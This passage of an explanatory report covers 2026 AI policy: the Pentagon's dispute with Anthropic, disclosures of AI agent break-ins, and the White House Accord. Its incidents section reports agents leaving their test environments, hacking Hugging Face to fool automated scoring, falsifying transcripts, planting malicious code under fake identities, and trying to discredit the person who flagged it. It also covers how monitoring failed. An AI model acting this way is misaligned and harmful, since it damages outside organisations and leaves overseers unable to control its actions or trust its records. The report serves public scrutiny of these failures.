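OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that The Information published, Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the department had supposedly agreed on was "safety theater". He presumably meant that technical checks around a model would not stop the uses Anthropic wanted its contract to forbid. He was describing a rival on the day he lost the customer, so his account needs independent support.

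The May 2026 agreements with eight AI companies came after Hegseth's January order, so they should contain the "any lawful use" clause unless he made exceptions. The clause would still allow a company to get a promise that the military will not do what the law already forbids. The main value of such a promise would be that, if its wording is fixed, it would still apply after a later change in the law. The clause is meant to exclude stricter limits, like Anthropic's on autonomous weapons. Outsiders usually know only what the parties announce about these terms.

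Acting in a personal capacity, employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. Their employers had a commercial reason to accept the clause, and after February the companies also knew the possible consequences of refusing it.

### Claimed losses and the losses a court has found

In California, Anthropic estimated that if all the measures stayed in force, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers tied to the department, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract had switched to a competitor's model for a project with the Food and Drug Administration.

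According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation *has cost* it billions, a stronger claim than the forecast in the court record. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, correctly notes that this is Anthropic's own estimate and that no court has awarded damages.

Lin found other kinds of harm: the violation of constitutional rights, damage to the company's reputation, and the loss of its right to be considered for federal work. She cited the revenue forecast as a reason for the injunction because the government had offered nothing to rebut it, but she did not calculate a loss herself. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her temporary order was protecting the company by then. The size of Anthropic's stock market listing in November suggests that investors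 did not expect the remaining designation to ruin the company.

For the example developer, the reach of a ban matters more than the contract. An agreement worth $200 million over two years brings in $100 million a year, less than one day of its $40 billion annual turnover. If a tenth of that turnover, $4 billion, comes from companies that also work for the military, Hegseth's ban on all commerce would have put all of it at risk. If a fifth of those companies' use of the model is for defence contracts, the FASCSA designation, which covers contractors' work for the department, would threaten about $800 million.

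The break-in by the example developer's model might matter less under FASCSA than the model's safety training. The statute is about what a person may do to a product, and nobody at the company intended the break-in. The company did deliberately train the model to refuse surveillance work, which is enough under the majority's reading.

For now, contractors whose agreements contain the relevant clauses may have to find out where they use Claude in government work, report that use, and end it if the department tells them to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks whether this applies to general office work will depend on the case. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the order as in effect despite the injunction in California.

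### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility. The company also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required.

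The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to accept when two federal courts have reached opposite conclusions about the motive for the same decision. Courts grant few such requests, but *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that this one will succeed, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident prediction, though the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling also help Anthropic. A rehearing would normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the designation would stay in force unless the court also suspended it.

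On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. He added that the department was not using Claude for "war activities". According to RedState's account of the case, Anthropic permits weapons development, and Lin found that it had offered to drop most of its limits, so Michael may have been describing older terms. No outlet had reported a decision on the rehearing by early December.

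## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and who was told

In 2026, AI agents entered outsiders' systems or targeted outsiders during training and testing, though nobody at the companies had asked them to. Four cases are public in some detail. No AI law clearly required anyone to tell the victims, so they found out only if their own security staff noticed or the organisation running the agents chose to tell them.

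### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had warnings weeks before the attack. In its technical report of 26 August, the company says that around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert during a test of hacking ability. Staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and staff took the service offline. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

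Agents soon reached the internet again and targeted Hugging Face to find ways to cheat on the test. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its live systems and downloaded four private code repositories. The company's security team cut them off on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's own account.

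Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Another alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to examine files the agents had stored, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials there. They contacted Hugging Face again, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) told the public on 21 July. A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

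### Anthropic's models and three organisations

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by Friday had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a model that was supposed to attack a simulated target instead gained access to a real organisation's systems. In the most serious case, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

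Anthropic set out to notify all three organisations on 27 July. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. OpenAI and Anthropic had also briefed the European Commission by the end of July.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed non-public data. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed older incidents and found this one in August. It told the government on 10 September, by email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI says the agent accessed no personal health records.

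Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public around 24 September and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. About two weeks of the public's wait came after the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra as well.

OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites in Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare agency's security staff might never have discovered the breach without the email.

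### The British institute's own tests

UK AISI, which is supposed to find this behaviour in other people's models, found some during its own tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with agents based on several models, which had reduced safeguards and internet access. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

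In the worst sequence of events, from 25 to 28 July, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies the person who warned the maintainer as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas. After the warning, the agent tried to discredit him from another account. UK AISI had not named him or the project.

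The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. It also told GitHub, where the agent had been active, before publishing its account on 4 August.

### How long each disclosure took

In the table, "discovery" is the day the organisation running the agents connected them to the intrusion. Some figures are ranges because the companies gave only the month for some dates.

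| | Intrusion to discovery | Discovery to telling the victim | Discovery to telling a government | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day | At most 11 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic, earliest case | 85 to 114 days | 3 days (two of three organisations) | At most 7 days | 6 days |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 44 to 74 days | 10 to 40 days | 10 to 40 days | About 3 to 8 weeks |
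| UK AISI | 3 days | At most 7 days (GitHub) | Same day | 7 days |

The Hugging Face figures start on 11 July, when agents began to compromise the company's live systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so staying silent would have been risky as well as wrong. The Medicare agency suspected nothing, and OpenAI took at least ten days to tell it. The email came 84 days after the intrusion.

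Anthropic's victims had not suspected anything either, yet Anthropic contacted two of them within three days, including a weekend. That makes it harder to attribute OpenAI's delay to the nature of the problem. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected.

The longest delays came before the companies knew about the break-ins. Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the tests ended, although it watched some high-risk tests as they ran. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large security campaign that Anthropic began in early April, the month of the first intrusion. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but it concedes that the campaign overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms. UK AISI's faster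 discovery was partly luck, because its general security monitoring caught the traffic and it had no system for watching the exercise itself.

Victims need to be told quickly because, until they know about a break-in, they can't change the passwords an agent has taken or check what else it did. Many organisations also have a legal duty to report breaches of personal data, which they can't do if they don't know about them.

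### What the companies stopped

OpenAI ended the hacking test on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the family of internal models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and those derived from it. Four days later staff shut down another version they had overlooked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the main model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company says it never intended to release the model. By giving it up, OpenAI therefore lost research time but no product. The two-week training pause in August was a larger sacrifice.

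OpenAI paused again in late September, halting all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. Press Trust of India traced the decision to an agent that contacted an outside chatbot during a training run on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. By mid-November OpenAI was training frontier models again.

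Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and paused its own tests more briefly. For several weeks it also suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. By 31 August it had resumed most of this training, though some environments stayed closed until staff could check them by hand. Outside testers could start again once they accepted new practices, such as no internet access by default and live monitoring that ends a run if the model goes beyond its instructions.

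Neither company let an outsider decide when it was safe to resume. Anthropic described the conditions for restarting fairly specifically, so others can at least judge whether they were enough.

### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to examine the Hugging Face attack. Their joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out the same day as OpenAI's.

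Three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice to answer their questions and supply more data. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. This was too much to read by hand, so they relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable.

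OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they reviewed came from 7 July or later. This excluded the agents' behaviour in training that spring, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of the incident. The investigators therefore could not examine why staff let the test continue after the June alert, which may be the most important question in judging OpenAI's conduct. The public's information about that decision comes mainly from OpenAI.

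The company could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, though the private version had more than a hundred. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

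Unusually, METR also discloses its own incentives. It depends on good relations with AI companies and knew that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but that it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with legal powers wouldn't have to weigh criticism of a company against future access.

In its first notice, OpenAI had said that agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Despite the limits on its investigation, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. It estimated that about 1,200 agents had communicated and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, so readers cannot assume that such records are complete.

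Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also noted the narrow dates. On the forum LessWrong, where the report is posted as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a commenter went further and accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms while taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like the US National Transportation Safety Board's after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require it after serious incidents.

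METR has since set out what a full investigation would require, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would run the models themselves, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In July Anthropic was discussing a METR review that would partly meet these requirements, with access to all the transcripts and some access to the models. Anthropic was still planning the review on 31 August. UK AISI said it also intended to commission a review from METR.

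### Openness on the companies' own terms

The companies have a good case that they told outsiders things nobody could have forced them to reveal at the time. Hugging Face's announcement did not identify the intruder, and OpenAI named it within a day of finding out. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching for incidents that no victim had reported, so OpenAI's disclosure led directly to Anthropic's. Both companies published embarrassing details, including, in OpenAI's report, the decision to let the June test continue.

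Some of the criticism for late disclosure is unfair, because a company can't disclose what it hasn't found. But OpenAI had found a good deal before 11 July. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI now says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. It can't plead ignorance over the Medicare breach, which it knew about by August.

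The "own terms" criticism applies most strongly to how the companies first described events. On 28 July OpenAI said it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its agents had used exposed credentials on other services. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. The later figure covers a longer period and possibly milder events, so the first statement may have been honest, but it gave outsiders a misleading sense of the scale.

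Anthropic's account also changed. On 30 July it wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. It contrasted them with OpenAI's incidents, partly because its own models had not broken out of anything and the newest had stopped when it realised the target was real. A month later it said the incidents also reflected two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but its first version appeared alongside OpenAI's disclosure, when most people were paying attention.

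Waiting for facts is a sound reason to delay a public report, since a mistaken one can mislead many people. It is a poor reason to delay warning the victim, who can change credentials and check its logs with little trouble even if the warning is incomplete. Kwon accepted this in Sydney, where he said that OpenAI had learned it was better "to inform even with partial information".

Disclosure can also be used against a company. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own admissions, which might lead other developers to say less. This is an argument for compulsory reporting, provided that the penalty for hiding an incident is larger than the trouble that follows from admitting one. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set clear expectations, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.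 He said OpenAI had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary conduct and should have talked to more people about it.

### The Australian inquiry

According to a campaign page of the activist group GetUp, Parliament set up its joint committee on AI on 20 August, three weeks before OpenAI emailed the Medicare agency. The Medicare breach then became the committee's main subject for a while. In late September the committee called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026)). Sam Altman declined and OpenAI sent Kwon, who opened the 6 October hearing with an apology. The committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

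Kwon said OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers because staff saw the matter as technical and looked for technical contacts. He said the company now notifies those affected even before it fully understands what happened. The week before, it had alerted the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours. Real-time monitoring of training made that possible, which suggests that faster notice depends as much on detecting intrusions as on being willing to report them.

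OpenAI is also searching its records back to November 2025, about 50 petabytes of data, using some 7,000 specialised chips at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no Australian case like OpenAI's. Nobody outside either company has checked these searches, and Australia could not easily do so because the companies hold the records.

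The government set up a taskforce on the breaches and began considering whether to make reporting compulsory and whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. No decision on either was publicly known by early December.

### Other official inquiries

Axios reported in September that US Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. A senator can call witnesses and publish what he learns, but he can't fine a company. Hawley is a Republican, and he will lose much of his power to compel answers when Democrats take over the Senate in January, unless they continue the inquiry.

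The Federal Trade Commission has stronger powers. On 30 September an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the commission can still ask about the break-ins. By early December, neither American inquiry was publicly known to have produced findings.

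The European Commission can also use its requests for information to ask OpenAI about the weeks that METR's terms left out, and California's attorney general can ask about them through his pending lawsuit. If the lawsuit goes ahead, lawyers could question under oath the staff who let the June test continue.

### The example developer after a break-in

Suppose the example developer links its model to the break-in on 1 March 2027. At Anthropic's pace in July, the organisation would hear by 4 March. At OpenAI's pace with Medicare, it would hear between 11 March and 10 April. The EU's code would have the developer report to the AI Office by 6 March, while the state deadlines may not apply. If the model took passwords, the organisation could keep using them for up to 40 days after the developer knew.

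## The White House Accord of September 2026

The outsiders who examined the Hugging Face attack had six days on OpenAI's premises, on terms that OpenAI set. Within weeks, Anthropic and OpenAI had offered outside evaluators more lasting access. Employees of AI companies had published a letter in July called *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay with a similar title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the developers, industry coordination on how fast to advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

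An evaluator who stays inside a company could learn of an alarm when the staff do. In June, OpenAI's staff decided that an alert gave no reason to stop a test, and under its terms, METR could not later examine that decision. The value of either pledge therefore depends on what the evaluators may see and whom they may tell. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies agreed on joint dates, including one for hiring outside auditors. The dates the White House announced included none for placing evaluators inside the companies.

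### What the companies signed

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the Accord at the White House. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. The signatories first accept that each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology and must develop it "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". The Accord then sets out four layers of "controls and audits".

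The first layer is internal controls. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". That clause is broader than California's law because it covers any unintended access, even if it hurts nobody and does little damage. But it sets no standard for the controls and no level of danger at which a company must stop training.

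The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure any problems get fixed. Companies promise to "empower" this team, but the text doesn't specify whether it can halt a test or a training run.

For the third layer, each company works with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose its auditor, who judges the controls against the company's own intentions. So, as in Illinois, a company with weak controls could pass. Amodei's embedded evaluators would satisfy this clause, but it seems that a firm that visits once a year would too.

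The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditors and makes sure the company deals with what they find. OpenAI already had a board committee that oversaw its safety decisions. Such a committee lets the auditors report to someone above the managers who run the training. It is less independent where one person can replace the directors, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta because he controls most of the votes.

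The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They said they were committed to the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies". The accord sets no penalty for a company that falls short and names no official to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

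Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had joined the July 2023 commitments. Four of the seven companies that made those commitments signed the accord: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Hindustan Times lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the company's signatory, while AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) names Altman.

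In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms for Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Only the first of Amodei's three steps has a counterpart in the four layers, and that counterpart is looser. The companies made no promise about the pace of development or cooperation with other countries.

### How the wording differs from 2023

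| | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| When companies check a model | Before release | "During training and deployment" |
| What outsiders do | Attack the model to find dangerous behaviour | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| Who receives the results | Governments, other companies and, through published reports, the public | A committee of the company's board |
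| Protection of model weights | Promised | Not among the four layers |
| Relation to law | Companies keep the promises until regulation replaces them | It "may make sense" to turn the steps into law |
| Penalty | None | None |

The Accord is better than the 2023 promises on timing, since the summer's break-ins happened before release, but worse on openness. In 2023 the companies promised to publish, so Wang and colleagues could search for what the companies had published and score it, though imperfectly. An outsider would find little to score under the Accord, because a company can keep all four of its promises without publishing anything about the results.

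### The Senate bill that one objection stopped

On the day of the signing, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a bill that would have made reviews of advanced models mandatory. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* calls it the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 and lists fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim as co-sponsors.

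Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that avoids a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that, according to Warner's office, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Two of Warner's other bills, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate. The AI bill failed without a vote, so the outcome doesn't show that a majority opposed it.

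Warner had no deal with the Republicans who then ran the Senate. On the morning of the companies' voluntary promise, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even be able to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. So the Senate had no agreed text that day that could have bound the companies.

The prospects for a bill improved somewhat in November. Cruz said he hoped the parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wants strong requirements for third-party evaluation, which could turn the Accord's third layer into a legal duty. He also wants a special committee to handle AI, an idea Cruz thinks "makes no sense". Some incoming Democratic committee leaders in the House have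 lobbied against a similar panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Semafor. The dispute over committees could delay a bill that both parties say they want.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the December deadlines

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. It has to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Crowell & Moring list its four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, under secretary of war; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

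Two of them have other dealings with the signatories. Michael led the Pentagon's failed talks with Anthropic and was still calling the company a supply chain risk in late November. Ferguson's commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The president created the Force without a statute, so it can question and embarrass the companies but has no power of its own to fine them.

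The report would be due on 1 February 2027 if the deadline is counted from the announcement. Gold (2026) writes in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the count began when the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make the report due on 12 February. At that first official meeting, the Force also commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

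On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on dates, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting in place controls that monitor its models' alignment and prevent unexpected access to outside systems. The companies also "committed to having in place minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027. The promise about the board is weaker. Each company "will aim to" have an independent committee meet by that date to review its compliance with the Accord.

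Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, but they don't include one for a finished audit, and the auditors may start up to a month before the minimum standards exist. The companies will also settle those standards before the Force's report is due, so the report can influence the standards only if the Force shares its conclusions early or the companies revise the standards afterwards.

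The White House statement also gave the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Officials had evidently assessed such findings, although none of the Accord's four layers requires a company to share them.

### Self-policing and its critics

Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and, as AP reports, resists anything that could hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. Speed is the stronger argument for the Accord. Illinois will not require an outside audit until 2028, while six large companies have agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026. The companies can also tighten their standards after the next incident without waiting for a legislature. The Accord's controls apply during training, which the EU AI Act may not cover.

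Zuckerberg posted that the promises "should give people more confidence" in the technology. People outside the companies have little basis for that confidence unless they can see whether the controls work. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told AP that "as the models are getting more powerful, it's harder to conduct oversight of them". Her institute wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. Amodei said last year that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and it's odd to leave developers to manage a risk that large on their own.

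Senator Elizabeth Warren made a different argument after a hearing on 3 December with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who signed the Accord. The hearing examined whether his personal conduct could have helped China obtain restricted chips. Warren said his conduct showed that he could not be trusted and that Congress must pass laws. That may be a good reason for stricter export rules, but it is weak evidence of whether a laboratory will monitor its models. The record of the 2023 commitments is better evidence. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, a promise that outsiders could hardly check, and most of the Accord's promises are also hard for outsiders to check.

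MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, criticised AI executives for backing measures that, in his view, would exempt them from antitrust law and give them a part in writing the regulations. He wants companies to pay for damage done by agents they designed recklessly. Liability would help victims who can identify the company responsible, and it gives every developer a reason to be careful, whether or not it signed an agreement. However, courts act after the damage, which is too late for the catastrophes that worry Amodei.

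Crowell & Moring warn that the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set standards may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A shared standard for monitoring models is probably easier to defend in court than an agreement to build them more slowly. The Accord's narrower scope may therefore protect the companies legally, but it leaves out the step that Amodei considered necessary.

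The administration is right about speed, but the critics are right about checking. A law could fix the checking problem without losing the Accord's head start by requiring companies to publish the auditor's name and a summary of the findings. The companies could also publish both voluntarily in January.

### Could a broken promise count as deception?

A court cannot order a company to keep the Accord simply because it signed, but it may punish the company for misleading people about what it has done. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The commission usually asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable customer and whether it matters to the customer's decision. Since the late 1990s, the commission has used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including policies that no law required.

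To treat a broken promise as deception, the commission would generally have to show that the company never meant to keep it, or went on advertising the promise after abandoning it. A false statement of fact is easier to challenge. "We are committed to robust controls" is vague and probably safe, but if a company announces in January that it has hired an independent auditor, that claim can be checked. The December deadlines matter legally because they push companies towards specific statements that can be disproved if they are untrue.

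The companies could answer that nobody chooses a chatbot because of a one-page agreement. That is plausible for most consumers, but less so for a bank or hospital that asks about safety before signing a contract. The Accord also presents safe development as a way to build trust with "customers".

Investors can sue separately. Under the general antifraud rule, they must usually prove that a company made a materially false statement knowingly or recklessly and that they lost money when the truth came out. For statements in a prospectus, a company can be liable even for an honest mistake. A company that falsely describes its Accord controls in a prospectus, such as Anthropic's, would therefore take a greater legal risk than if it used the same words in a blog post. Courts often dismiss suits over general assurances about safety because they find that no reasonable investor relies on them.

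States have two other ways to hold signatories to the Accord. One is to use a company's public statements against it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already relies partly on the claim that the company told the public it had its models under control. The other is California's SB 53, which requires a large developer to comply with its published framework. If a signatory copies the Accord's controls into that framework and then ignores them, California can seek a penalty. A cautious lawyer might therefore leave the controls out of the framework.

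The federal route is the least certain, because Ferguson, who would bring a deception case, also helps lead the body carrying out the Accord. He will know more than most regulators about what the companies promised, but he would have to accuse a company of breaking an agreement that bears the president's signature. Even if he did, the commission generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order first and can seek fines if the company violates that order.

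### The example developer under the Accord

Suppose the example developer signed the Accord and met both deadlines, and on 1 March 2027 it links its model to the break-in. The controls were meant to prevent such a break-in. The internal team should find out why they failed and make sure staff fix them, and the board committee should receive a report. The external auditor may also examine the failure if the contract covers it. None of the four layers requires the developer to tell the government, the public or the organisation whose system the model entered.

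The developer owes no fine under the Accord, but it could be liable under state law if it misdescribes what happened. For example, the auditor might report serious gaps in April, and in May the company might email 100,000 business customers in California that independent auditors have confirmed its controls work. The state's attorney general could then sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted every email as a violation, which it need not do, the maximum would be $250 million, or a little over two days of the company's revenue.

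## Voters, polls and political money

The companies that signed the Accord promised to build public trust, which was low. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,410 American adults. It found that 59 percent had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Even so, 58 percent were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent were more worried that it would go too far. These answers are consistent, since a person can want stricter rules and doubt that officials will write good ones. Eighteen months later the Los Angeles Times still cited the 58 percent figure in *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

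### What the polls measure

Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2025, half of the 5,023 adults surveyed were more concerned and 10 percent were more excited. The concerned share rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2023, after ChatGPT had reached a mass audience, and then barely changed for two years. The worry therefore predates the break-ins of 2026. About half of each party's supporters were more concerned than excited, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026).

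In spring 2025, Gallup and a think tank called the Special Competitive Studies Project asked 3,128 adults to choose between two policies. Eighty percent wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while nine percent wanted development to go as fast as possible even with fewer rules. Seventy-two percent said independent experts should test AI systems for safety, an approach closer to the Illinois audit than to a company's own testing.

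Gallup's 80 percent result is good evidence that few Americans want a race without rules, but weak evidence of support for any particular bill. The question mentioned that rules could slow development, but people might answer differently if they were told that a rival country would get ahead. "Rules" is also easy to support because each person can imagine the rules they would like.

Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in early 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited, against a median of 34 percent across the countries and 16 percent in South Korea. Americans were also split on their own country's ability to regulate AI effectively, with 44 percent trusting it to and 47 percent not, while the median level of trust was 55 percent. Across the same countries, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate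 AI, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Few respondents will have read the EU AI Act, so their answers probably reflect what they think of the EU, the US and China in general.

### The midterms and the exit poll

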